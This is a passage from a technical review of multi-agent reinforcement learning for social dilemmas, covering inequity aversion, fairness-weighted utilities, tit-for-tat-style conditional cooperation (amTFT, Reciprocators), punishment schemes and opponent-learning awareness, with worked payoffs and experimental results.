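The generous agent in the third column cooperates with anyone. The agent in the last column cooperates with a cooperator (which gives it 3 rather than 2) and defects against a defector (1 rather than −5), so its game is now a Stag Hunt. With two agents, the formula is a weighted sum whose weight depends on who is ahead. When ahead, an agent maximises (1 − β) × own + β × other's, so its λ is β. When behind, it maximises (1 + α) × own − α × other's, so its λ is −α. In any Prisoner's Dilemma with equal roles, it therefore cooperates with a cooperator once β reaches (T − R)/(T − S), the same threshold as for λ, but never with a defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no fixed λ produces this behaviour.

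However, envy makes cooperation harder to start. With β = 0.6 and no envy (α = 0), a learner moves towards cooperation if its partner cooperates more than half the time. If α rises to 1, the partner has to cooperate more than six times in seven.

### Inequity aversion in Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Hughes and colleagues carried the formula over to Markov games by applying it to the running sums of reward described earlier. Each agent's sum follows

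eⱼ(t) = γκ × eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where γ is the discount factor and κ is a decay setting below 1. At every step, the agent receives its own reward minus the two Fehr–Schmidt penalties, computed on these sums. An apple therefore goes on producing a penalty for as long as it remains in the sum. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, the penalties from one apple add up to about nine times the first one, so values of α and β from one-shot games do not carry over directly.

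In the experiments, groups of five agents played Clean Up and Commons Harvest, both with a fining beam. Each agent had its own neural networks and trained with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which one network chooses actions and another estimates future return, while 24 copies of the agent play in parallel. Each agent saw a 15-by-15 window around itself, plus everyone's running sum. The baseline agents, which were selfish and also trained with A3C, failed in both games. The best settings were α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt.

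In Clean Up, groups of five guilty agents earned a high collective return, with two of the agents consistently cleaning large amounts of waste. Guilt solved the problem only when most of the group had it, and envy brought no improvement. In Commons Harvest, five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones. Envy helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent fined the others when they overharvested, which kept the apples from running out.

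Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what cooperation requires in each game. In Clean Up, a guilty agent can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning creates apples for the others, whereas fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive to it. In Commons Harvest, cooperating means leaving apples alone. Guilt is a noisy signal there because who is ahead at a given moment depends on the exact arrangement of apples. Fining an agent that overharvests punishes it at the right time and place.

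The need for many guilty agents follows from the formula. In the fund that doubles each of five agents' contributions and divides the money equally, a contributor loses 0.6 on each unit it gives. An agent that keeps its unit ends up 1 ahead of every contributor. If k of the other four contribute, its guilt is βk/4, and it prefers to contribute only if this is at least 0.6. At β = 0.9, at least three of the others must contribute. A single guilty agent among selfish ones therefore keeps its money, whereas an agent that maximises a weighted sum with λ of at least 0.6 contributes whatever the others do.

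### A penalty that arrives early

Hughes and colleagues argue that a fairness penalty helps agents with temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later reward. In principle, agents could learn the long-term consequences of their actions without the penalty. But an agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains 1 immediately, while the resulting loss is spread over the rest of the episode and mixed up with the effects of everything else that five agents did. An agent learning from sampled episodes easily picks up the gain and misses the loss. The penalty arrives within a few steps, while the offending action is still recent.

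To test this, they delayed the guilt penalty in Clean Up and the envy penalty in Commons Harvest. The benefit disappeared in both games. This is good evidence that timing matters, but weaker evidence that fairness does, because the experiment did not include an equally prompt penalty that didn't depend on comparing agents. A penalty for eating the last apple in a patch might have worked just as well. But such a rule requires the designer to know which act does the harm, and inequity aversion does not.

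The early warning also depends on defection producing a gap. If every agent strips the field at the same speed, all of them earn the same and none incurs a penalty. Wei and colleagues found something close to this when they trained pairs of agents in Commons Harvest. Selfish pairs had an equality score of 0.99 while using up the apples. Inequity-averse pairs scored 0.93 and had the lowest collective return of the four methods compared, at 0.43 apples per step against 0.49 for selfish pairs and 0.58 for pairs with equal concern. (In October 2026, researchers again found that inequity-averse agents given the others' true rewards did badly in Commons Harvest, as a later section describes.)

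### What envy costs when agents can punish

In Commons Harvest, envy led the group to eat more apples, but fines cancelled much of the resulting gain in returns. Each fine takes 1 unit of reward from the agent that fires and 50 from its target, which together equal the reward from eating 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues report that the group lost "huge amounts of collective resource" to fines.

An envious agent fines readily because it counts the target's loss as a gain. In a single comparison between two agents, with no guilt, a fine that wipes out a lead of g is worth the reward the agent gives up to impose it when αg is more than 1. At α = 5, the lead only has to exceed 0.2, which is less than a single apple. This holds however the rival got ahead, and whether or not a fine will improve its behaviour. In Commons Harvest the agent ahead is often the one overharvesting, which makes envy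 useful, but an agent can also be ahead because it is luckier or more skilful.

A smaller experiment shows that envious agents punish others even when no one can learn from the punishment. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and gave the poorer agent a button that removed the apples its neighbour had not yet collected. Envious agents pressed the button, but selfish agents never did, since it brought them nothing. In two companion games, guilty agents pressed buttons that gave apples to the other room, even when the apples came out of their own supply.

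Envy does not reliably lead to useful policing either. In Wei and colleagues' version of Clean Up, agents of every kind fired fines at random early in training, which made their returns negative. All of them, including the inequity-averse ones, quickly learned to stop.

### Fairness between unequal agents

The Fehr–Schmidt penalties treat a difference in reward as a sign that an agent has behaved badly. That is reasonable only if agents that behave alike earn similar rewards. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, examine what happens when they do not. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with prison sentences as payoffs, in which a previous conviction adds five years to each of B's sentences. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

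| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| A defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

A is always ahead of B, so only A's guilt and B's envy matter. If A cooperates, B is 5 behind after cooperating and 2 behind after defecting, so envy adds 3α to B's ordinary temptation of 1. By cooperating, A gives up 1 year and narrows its lead by 3, whichever action B takes, so A cooperates even with a defector once β exceeds one third. The agents then settle on A cooperating and B defecting. A gets −3 when it could have guaranteed itself −2, and B gains by defecting, so A's aversion to inequity has caused it to be exploited in the full sense.

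Demir and colleagues propose rescaling each agent's running sum by the lowest and highest values it has reached so far, so that 0 is the agent's worst and 1 its best. In the prison game, both agents then score 0.67 when they cooperate. If one cheats, the cheat scores 1 and the cooperator scores 0, regardless of which agent cheats. They also give each agent its own multiplier on the social penalties, larger for agents with more influence over the environment. Finally, the agents stop relying on a global feed of everyone's rewards. Each keeps an estimate for every other agent, updates it when that agent is in view, and otherwise copies the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see.

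They tested this with independent learners in games with two types of agent. In Coins, a red and a blue agent collect coins of both colours, and taking a coin of the other's colour lowers the other agent's return by more than the coin is worth. One agent received a reward of 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. Selfish learners took every coin they could reach and averaged a return of zero. Standard inequity aversion produced some cooperation, though the agent with the higher reward in particular struggled to learn it. With the three changes, both agents learned to take only their own coins, and did so faster.

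In a Commons Harvest game with ten agents, half of them earned three times as much per apple as the other half. Under standard inequity aversion, the low earners were penalized so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues also tried the SVO objective of McKee and colleagues with a target of 45°, which rewards equality. The two types then fired the time-out beam equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game, which suggests that the low earners were aiming at them. Removing a high earner narrows the gap in returns even if that agent has done nothing wrong. With the changes, the difference in time spent out of the game disappeared, and returns rose.

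These comparisons test the three changes together, so they do not show how much the rescaling contributes on its own. Rescaling also does not settle what unequal agents owe each other. If two agents are each at the top of their own range, it treats them as equally well off, even if one earns three times as much for the same apple. Another problem is that each agent's range comes from its experience. Suppose one agent's running sum has never risen above 2 because a rival takes nearly everything, while the rival's has reached 20. When they stand at 2 and 20, both score 1, so the measured inequity is zero. Demir and colleagues set the multipliers by hand for each type of agent and leave learning them to future work.

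### Building fairness into the total

Another way to value fairness is to drop the penalties and give more weight to gains for agents that have little. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, do this by taking logarithms. For two agents, their objective amounts to

U = (1 − λ) × log(own) + λ × log(other's).

Doubling a return adds the same amount to its logarithm whether the return goes from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200. When every agent counts equally, maximising the sum of the logarithms of the returns is the same as maximising their product, and hence the Nash welfare. Unlike an envious agent, an agent with this objective never gains utility by making another agent worse off and nobody better off.

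Xu and colleagues derive the minimum weight λ that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, log(T/R)/log(T/S). This is the earlier threshold with each payoff replaced by its logarithm. The same substitution gives log(P/S)/log(T/S) as the minimum weight at which the agent cooperates even with a defector. The logarithms require positive payoffs, so the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 needs a constant added to every payoff, and both thresholds depend on the constant chosen.

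| Objective | Payoffs T, R, P, S | Cooperates with a cooperator from | Cooperates with a defector from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 5, 3, 1, 0 | λ = 0.40 | λ = 0.20 |
| Logarithms, 1 added | 6, 4, 2, 1 | λ = 0.23 | λ = 0.39 |
| Logarithms, 10 added | 15, 13, 11, 10 | λ = 0.35 | λ = 0.24 |

With 1 added to each payoff, an agent with a weight between 0.23 and 0.39 cooperates with cooperators and protects itself against defectors, but with 10 added, no weight produces both behaviors. Adding a constant makes no difference when the agent maximizes a weighted sum of payoffs. When it maximizes a weighted sum of their logarithms, the constant determines how close to zero S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, is, and therefore how strongly the agent resists being cheated.

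In a Markov game, the logarithm applies to each agent's expected return from the start of the episode. The learning rule divides every agent's gain or loss by that agent's expected return, so an extra apple for an agent expecting 10 counts ten times as much as one for an agent expecting 100. Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Clean Up, using short episodes of 100 steps so that agents starting near the apples had an advantage. Agents that maximised the sum of the logarithms gathered about 120 apples in total and shared them fairly evenly. Agents that maximised the sum of returns gathered about 40, and only two of the seven learned to harvest. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 for equal shares and near 1 when one agent takes everything, was close to 0.8.

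The agents trained to maximise the total had the lower total. This must come from how the agents learn, since with perfect learning no other objective could produce a higher total. Xu and colleagues suggest that under a shared total an agent's reward depends little on its own actions (the cause of the lazy agent problem), and that dividing by expected returns reduces this noise. In a follow-up that fits this explanation, they varied how much each of the other six agents counted relative to oneself, and found that 0.7 worked best and full equality, at 1, worked worst. The evidence comes from one game in which, as they acknowledge, seven agents put little pressure on the supply of apples. They have no proof that the method converges and did not test it on a group with a selfish member.

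Wei and colleagues made the preference for equality adjustable. Their utility, which they apply to future returns, borrows a formula from economics with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For two agents it is

U = [(1 − λ) × ownᵖ + λ × other'sᵖ]^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum. As p falls, the agent gives more weight to equality, and at very large negative values only the lower of the two returns counts.

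In Clean Up, raising λ made pairs of agents clean more. Lowering p from 1 to −0.2 did not change the amount of cleaning, but the agents shared the work and the apples more equally. In the harder version of the game, the combined utility (λ = 0.7, p = 0.2) got both agents cleaning in nearly every run and produced an equality score of 0.77, compared with 0.06 for equal concern alone. Under standard inequity aversion, both agents cleaned in only two of ten runs, and the pair gathered 0.14 apples per step, less than half as many as with the combined utility. Inequity aversion closed the gap between the agents mostly by leading the free-rider to leave some apples, not by getting more waste cleaned.

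In Commons Harvest, most of the benefit came from concern for the partner. Agents with the combined utility collected 0.72 apples per step, but changing p between 1 and −1 in groups of five made no clear difference. A preference for equality adds little in a game where agents tend to end up with equal returns anyway.

### Are fair-minded agents harder to exploit?

Against a partner in the same position, an inequity-averse agent is harder to exploit than a generous one. Once it falls behind, its weight on the partner's return drops to zero or below, so it stops making sacrifices. Envy can also get it better terms. Suppose a partner proposes how to divide 10 points, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. An agent with α = 1 accepts a share of x only if x − (10 − 2x) is at least 0, so x must be at least a third of the points. A partner that learns from refusals has to offer that much, whereas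 a generous agent accepts any offer.

The CES utility gives similar protection if the agent's preference for equality is strong enough. With Wei and colleagues' settings for Clean Up, cooperating with a defector in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game is worth 5 × 0.7⁵ = 0.84 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent defects. With their Commons Harvest setting of p = 0.6, cooperating is worth 2.8, so the agent cooperates and a defector can exploit it. Wei and colleagues also note that their agents tend not to punish free-riders.

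In larger groups, agents that protect themselves from a free-rider can end cooperation for everyone. Suppose that four agents with β = 0.9 and one selfish agent share the fund from earlier. Without envy, the four keep contributing and earn 0.6 each, while the free-rider earns 1.6. If α is above 0.3, earning less than even one free-rider makes each of the four stop contributing. All five then earn nothing, which leaves the four worse off than when they tolerated the free-rider.

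Punishment lets an envious agent respond without giving up on the whole group, but the agent loses reward each time it fines another, while everyone benefits from the apples it saves. Hughes and colleagues report group totals for Commons Harvest, which don't show whether their one envious agent earned more or less than the four it policed.

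## The view that cooperation should depend on what the partner does

An agent that puts a fixed weight on its partner's return keeps giving to a partner that gives nothing back. Supporters of conditional cooperation want agents to learn both how to cooperate and when to stop. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) argue in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that agents that only restrain themselves cannot regulate partners that don't restrain themselves.

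The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the partner's last move. If it plays 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against a partner that always defects, it gets 0 in the first round and the defector gets 5. Both then defect and earn 1 per round, so tit-for-tat finishes with 99 points and the defector with 104.

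| Agent | Its total against a defector | The defector's total | A constant cooperator's total against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 500 | 300 |
| Tit-for-tat | 99 | 104 | 300 |
| Always defects | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat scores only 1 point less than the 100 it could have guaranteed itself. It also changes the partner's incentives. A partner that always defects earns 200 points more than one that always cooperates when playing against an unconditional cooperator, but 196 points less when playing against tit-for-tat.

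This works only if the partner cares enough about later rounds. Its best way to cheat is to defect, cooperate through one round of retaliation, and defect again, which earns it 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With a discount factor of γ, that sequence is worth 5/(1 − γ²), while steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is 2/3 or more. If both players know which round is last, the partner can always gain 2 by defecting in that round.

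Learning agents rarely find conditional rules on their own. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) trained pairs of learners that could respond to both players' last moves, so tit-for-tat was available to them. Each game started as if both had just cooperated, but the learners reliably cooperated only when the payoffs made cooperation the better choice in a single round. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore built the conditional rule into the agent.

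### Tit-for-tat with whole policies

In a Markov game, no single move is labelled "defect", so an agent cannot play tit-for-tat by copying its partner's last move. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), switches between two policies instead.

1. Before it meets a partner, the agent trains against a copy of itself twice. In one run each copy receives its own reward, which produces a selfish policy. In the other, each receives the sum of both rewards (equivalent to λ = 0.5), which produces a cooperative policy.
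2. The agent starts the real game with the cooperative policy. When the partner makes a move that the cooperative policy would not have made, the agent simulates what follows many times. Half the simulations begin with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative one, and in all of them both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is its gain from deviating.
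3. The agent keeps a running total of these gains. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent calculates how many steps of selfish play would cost the partner more than α times that total, where α is greater than 1.
4. It plays the selfish policy for that many steps, resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, the partner gains 2 points by defecting and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection that follows. With α = 1.5, the agent punishes each defection for two rounds. Over 100 rounds against a constant defector, the agent would cooperate 34 times and earn 66, while the defector would earn 236. The agent does worse than tit-for-tat here because it returns to cooperation whether or not the partner has changed. The defector would still have done better by cooperating throughout, which would have earned it 300. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest increasing α after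 each punishment to limit the agent's losses.

They tested the method in Coins, where an agent gains 1 point for taking any coin and loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. They also tested a "grim trigger" agent, which switches permanently to the selfish policy as soon as its partner departs from the cooperative one.

| Agent | Return with a copy of itself | Return with a selfish partner | Selfish partner's return |
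|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | −56 | 109 |
| Selfish | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 32 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Against a selfish partner, the amTFT agent scored 16 points less than a selfish agent did, and the cooperative agent scored 58 less. A partner that always cooperated with amTFT scored 65, about twice what the selfish partner scored. Grim trigger did no better than selfish play even when paired with a copy of itself, because two cooperative players can move differently without either harming the other. The amTFT agent ignores such differences because it responds to the partner's gains rather than its moves.

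Lerer and Peysakhovich then let a new self-interested learner train against each kind of agent in Coins. It learned to exploit the cooperative agent and to grab every coin against the selfish one. Against amTFT it learned to cooperate, and both players earned more. An owner who cares only about their own agent's return therefore has a reason to choose amTFT. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat the experiment in their version of Pong because training was unstable.

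### Judging a partner by results

An amTFT agent has to see its partner's moves, know its partner's rewards and simulate the game. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, remove most of these requirements by having the agent look only at its own rewards while it plays. Their test game, Fishery, puts two agents on opposite sides of a lake, where neither can see the other. Young fish are worth 1, but those left alone swim to the other side and mature into fish worth 3. An agent that catches young fish therefore lowers its partner's rewards without being seen.

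The agent first trains a cooperative and a selfish policy as before. It then estimates its average reward when both players cooperate and when it cooperates with a defector, and sets a threshold between the two:

threshold = (1 − α) × reward with a cooperator + α × reward with a defector.

Here α is a leniency setting between 0 and 1. The agent cooperates when its average reward is above the threshold and plays selfishly when it is below. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, in the long run, a cooperative partner gets full cooperation, and a partner that pushes the agent below the threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The proof requires that average rewards settle at the same level wherever the game starts.

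However, the guarantee still allows occasional cheating. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 2.85. If the partner began defecting after 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent's average would not fall below the threshold until the sixth defection. If the partner then cooperated once while the agent defected, the agent would receive 5 and its average would rise back above 2.85. Compared with continued mutual cooperation, the partner would have gained 12 from its defections and lost 3 in the final round.

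An agent that judges its partner by results can also take too long to detect a defector. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's Pong game, a player that scores earns 1 point and the other loses 2. Against a selfish partner, the results-based agent earned 4.6 points less than a selfish agent would have. amTFT's shortfall was similar, at 5.2. They then changed the penalty to a 10% chance of losing 20 points, which keeps the average loss the same. Over 1,000 steps, the results-based agent's shortfall grew to 12.2, while amTFT's was 3.1, because amTFT responds to the expected harm as soon as the partner acts. Partners of the results-based agent now earned 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating.

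### Making reciprocity part of the reward

Both methods need a cooperative policy before the game begins, but Zhou and colleagues' agents, called Reciprocators, don't. They learn alongside their partners and receive an extra reward for responding to help with help and to harm with harm.

The extra reward depends on value influence, which measures how much one agent's action changes another's expected return. A Q-value is an estimate of an agent's expected return from a given state and set of actions. To find the partner's influence, the Reciprocator takes its own Q-value for the actions just played and subtracts its average Q-value over the actions the partner usually takes in that state. Suppose only immediate payoffs count in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the partner cooperates half the time. A cooperating Reciprocator gets 3 if the partner cooperates and 0 if it defects, so its average is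 1.5. The partner's influence is therefore +1.5 when it cooperates and −1.5 when it defects.

The Reciprocator keeps a running balance of what it owes the partner:

new balance = old balance + partner's influence on it − its influence on the partner.

Its extra reward at each step is the product

old balance × its influence on the partner.

If the balance is −1.5, an action that lowers the partner's expected return by 1 earns the Reciprocator an extra reward of 1.5. The action also moves the balance to −0.5, so further retaliation earns less. When the balance is positive, the Reciprocator earns the extra reward by helping the partner.

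Zhou and colleagues tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two self-interested learners averaged −1.98. When one played a Reciprocator instead, the learner averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03. They also tried a partner that had trained over many runs to steer how others learn, a technique covered in the next section. It averaged −0.65 against a self-interested learner, which got −1.88, but gained little against a Reciprocator, at −0.98 to −1.06. In Coins, the Reciprocator led a self-interested learner to favour coins of its own colour.

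A Reciprocator compares its partner's behaviour with that partner's own habits, whereas amTFT compares it with a cooperative policy. If a partner always does the same thing, good or bad, its influence is zero, so the Reciprocator has nothing to repay and falls back on its ordinary reward. In one version of the experiment, this produced cycles in which the Reciprocator began to exploit a reliably cooperative partner, the partner started defecting, and the extra reward pushed the Reciprocator back towards cooperation. Zhou and colleagues estimate the partner's habits from a store of past episodes, which makes it harder for a partner to pass off a sudden change for the worse as normal.

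Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents to match how nice another agent is. These "imitators" estimate how much each action helps or harms others and add up the effects, giving recent actions the most weight. They lose more reward the further their own total is from that of a selfish learner, the "innovator". If the innovator behaves badly, the imitators soon do too, which hurts the innovator. Groups of five with one innovator did better in Clean Up and in a version of Commons Harvest. When training continued without imitators, the innovator went back to free-riding. In Coins, imitation did better than selfishness but fell short of amTFT's near-perfect cooperation.

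Other researchers have looked for guarantees about the learning algorithm. Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, call an algorithm a learning equilibrium if no player can raise its long-run score by abandoning it while the others keep using it. Their algorithm cooperates with copies of itself and retaliates against players that deviate, and they prove that it is a learning equilibrium in repeated symmetric games. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, have agents follow an agreed schedule for learning to maximise a shared welfare function. Each agent tries to infer from the other's behaviour whether the other is keeping to the schedule, and punishes it if not.

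These guarantees depend on which algorithms the other players use. Loftin (2022) proved that no algorithm is certain to learn to cooperate with adaptive partners whose strategies are unknown, even if those partners are cooperative in a reasonable sense. For example, a learner that defects against a grim-trigger partner to see what happens will find out that the partner punishes defection, but by then the partner will never cooperate again.

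### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Most of these methods give an agent access to its partner's rewards at some stage. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only the agent's own rewards, the state of the game and both players' actions.

The agent starts by learning a three-part model of its partner. An encoder keeps a running memory of the states and actions so far. An inference function condenses that memory into a few numbers that describe how the partner is currently behaving. A conjecture function predicts how the partner would respond to an action the agent is considering, given those numbers and the state. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes sudden changes in the description of the partner.

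The agent also learns an ordinary Q-function for itself, Q(own action, partner's action). To estimate how an outcome looks from the partner's side, it swaps the two actions and asks what it would expect to earn in the partner's place. This gives two scores for each action:

cooperative score = Q(own, partner's) + α × Q(partner's predicted, own)

defecting score = Q(own, partner's) − α × Q(partner's predicted, own).

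The agent trains a separate policy on each score, and each score has its own α. The first score is a weighted sum with λ = α/(1 + α), except that the agent estimates the partner's return from its own experience. The second score puts a negative weight on the partner's return, so this agent's alternative to cooperation is to harm the partner, whereas amTFT's is to play selfishly. Swapping the actions makes sense only if both players have the same actions and the game works the same way for both, though their payoffs may differ in size.

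To decide when to switch, the agent keeps a statistic G that starts at zero. At each step it works out how much value it would expect if the partner acted as its own cooperative policy would, and subtracts the value it gets from the partner's actual move. Calling this shortfall δ, the update is

G = max(0, previous G + δ).

When G exceeds a set limit, the agent follows its defecting policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets G to zero and cooperates again. Because G never falls below zero, a partner cannot use earlier good behaviour to offset later defections, as it can against Peysakhovich and Lerer's running average.

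Morri and colleagues tested the method in repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Traveler's Dilemma, and in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player Clean Up on a small grid. They first paired agents that used only the cooperative policy. These pairs earned the highest possible total reward in all three simpler games, with equal and unequal payoffs, and the highest total of any method in CleanUp-Lite. One of the methods they beat, QMIX, trains agents on the pair's total reward but failed to find the best outcome in any of the three simpler games. This is surprising because the total in this Prisoner's Dilemma rises from 2 to 4 to 6 as more agents cooperate, so an agent trained on it should find cooperation easily. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against sharing rewards.

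The more important test used a self-interested partner trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives average payoffs per round. In the switching column, the agent learned both of its policies while playing.

| Game | Cooperative policy only: agent, PPO partner | Total for two PPO agents | Total for switching agent and PPO partner | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
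| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.7, 3.7 | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.9, 3.8 | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 4.9, 8.5 | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner exploited the agent that only cooperated. This is expected if the agent maximizes a weighted sum of both players' returns. With the payoffs used here (4, 3, 1 and 0), it starts cooperating with cooperators and with defectors at the same weight, λ = 0.25, so no weight makes it cooperate only with cooperators. Switching solved the problem, as the pair's total came close to 6, which is possible only if both cooperate almost all the time. The total rose by less in the Traveler's Dilemma, and it does not show how the two players split it.

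In CleanUp-Lite, switching helped less. Two PPO agents scored a total of 14, the switching agent and its PPO partner 16, and the agent that only cooperated and its partner 18. With five runs and margins of 2 to 5 points, the order is uncertain. The switching agent got its partner to clean more, but it punished mainly by zapping, which takes the other player out of the game for five rounds and so keeps it from cleaning. Morri and colleagues conclude that retaliation is less useful when the main difficulty is dividing up the work.

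### Mistaken retaliation

Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another mistake occurs. That mistake is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to start mutual defection, which lasts until the next mistake. If mistakes are rare and independent, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player averages 2.25 instead of 3, the same as if both had tossed coins. This is true however rare the mistakes are, provided the game lasts long enough.

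The learned versions of tit-for-tat avoid endless retaliation by returning to cooperation after a fixed punishment or when their rewards recover. They still make mistakes because they rely on estimates of what the partner has done. In Coins, two amTFT agents earned 63 each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators. A higher threshold for punishment would reduce mistaken punishments but leave more small defections unpunished.

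An agent can also mistake a different kind of cooperation for defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that any two cooperative policies work well together and divide the rewards in the same way. In Clean Up, one agent might expect the players to take turns cleaning while its partner expects one of them to specialise in it. Each could then treat the other as a defector and punish it, although both are trying to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave the choice between such arrangements to the designer.

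### Blame in larger groups

With two players, an agent knows who defected and can punish that player, which is why Morri and colleagues limited their method to pairs. In a larger group, an agent that stops contributing punishes everyone. In the earlier example of a fund that doubles five agents' contributions, each agent gains 1 per round if all contribute one unit, while a lone free-rider gains 1.6.

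Suppose each agent contributes only if all four others did in the previous round. No agent can then gain more than once by free-riding, but a single constant defector reduces every agent's gain to 0. If each agent instead requires only three other contributors, the other four can keep contributing despite one defector. That defector gains 1.6 every round and has no reason to change. The other four have a reason to keep contributing, because cooperation would end if one of them stopped.

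A collective threat can still work on partners that respond to it. *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games* (2018) proves that one player can adopt a strategy under which every opponent gets its best possible payoff only if all players cooperate, and no alliance of opponents can do better than it would under full cooperation. But the players in that game choose only whether to contribute, and the proof does not extend to Markov games with many possible actions.

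In some groups, agents cannot repay a favour directly. If A can help only B, B only C, and C only A, B cannot reward A for its help. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a graph-based tit-for-tat for such cases. The question of blame did not arise in Eccles and colleagues' groups of five because all four imitators followed the same innovator.

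### Who pays for punishment

If agents can fine one another, they can punish a free-rider without harming the rest of the group. But imposing a fine lowers the punisher's own reward, so each agent has an incentive to leave punishment to the others. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) try to limit this loss by having agents punish only when it seems to work.

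Each of their agents trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. In each situation, the network gives every action available to the other agent a probability, which is higher for more harmful actions. An action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely, and the fine increases with that probability. The agent checks, over successive stretches of the game, whether the other agent is defecting less often. At first it punishes every defection, but it becomes less likely to punish as the share of stretches without improvement rises.

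For a public fund, Tang and colleagues derive how large a fine must be. Suppose that n agents can each contribute e, and the fund multiplies contributions by r and divides them equally. A contributor gives up e and gets back er/n. If each of the other n − 1 agents fines a defector by δ, contributing is better when

er/n − e + (n − 1)δ > 0.

With five agents, e = 1 and r = 3, δ has to exceed 0.1. In the experiments, agents cooperated fully when δ was at least 0.3, for every cost of punishing tested, up to 1.4. When δ was 0.2, they cooperated fully only if punishing cost 0.4 or less.

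The derivation assumes that all four other agents punish. If only one does, its fine has to exceed 0.4. The cost of punishing drops out of the calculation because an agent pays it whether or not it contributes, so the formula gives no reason to punish. The agents punish because a built-in rule requires it. An agent that contributed but left the fining to others would avoid the cost and still benefit, so punishment has the same free-rider problem as contribution.

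The method worked well in four games with 2 to 12 players when all agents used it. In Foraging, for example, twelve agents learned to protect a resource that some of them could permanently damage, and the group collected 439 points. The group collected 61 when an untrained network replaced the one that detects defections. These totals leave out the fines and what agents gave up to impose them, so they overstate what the agents kept if punishment continued. Hughes and colleagues found that such losses can cancel much of the benefit.

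Adaptation made almost no difference to those totals. Agents that punished every defection also collected 439 in Foraging, because all of them soon learned to avoid fines and there was little left to punish. Adaptation did matter against partners that followed fixed rules. The adaptive agent gradually stopped fining a partner that always defected, while the non-adaptive version kept giving up reward to impose fines that had no effect. But a punisher that stops when fines fail also gives its partner a reason to ignore them. Tang and colleagues tested partners that followed fixed rules and ordinary learners, but none trained specifically to keep defecting until the fines stopped.

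## The view that agents can stay self-interested

The methods described so far build concern for others, or a rule for repaying them, into the agent. Other researchers argue that agents can cooperate while each maximises only its own return. Some have the agent take into account that its partner is learning, so that it cooperates because this teaches the partner to cooperate too. Others let agents transfer reward to each other, so that each agent's return includes part of the others'. These approaches are appealing when the agents belong to different people, because nobody has to run an agent that works for someone else. But an agent that steers its partner has to know something about how the partner learns, and transfers work only if agents cannot back out of them.

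### Anticipating the partner's next step

An independent learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma drifts towards defection because it treats its partner as fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) changed only that assumption in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent, named after the paper's title, changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its expected return after the partner's next learning step, Δθ₂.

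1. The agent assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, so Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of the partner's step.
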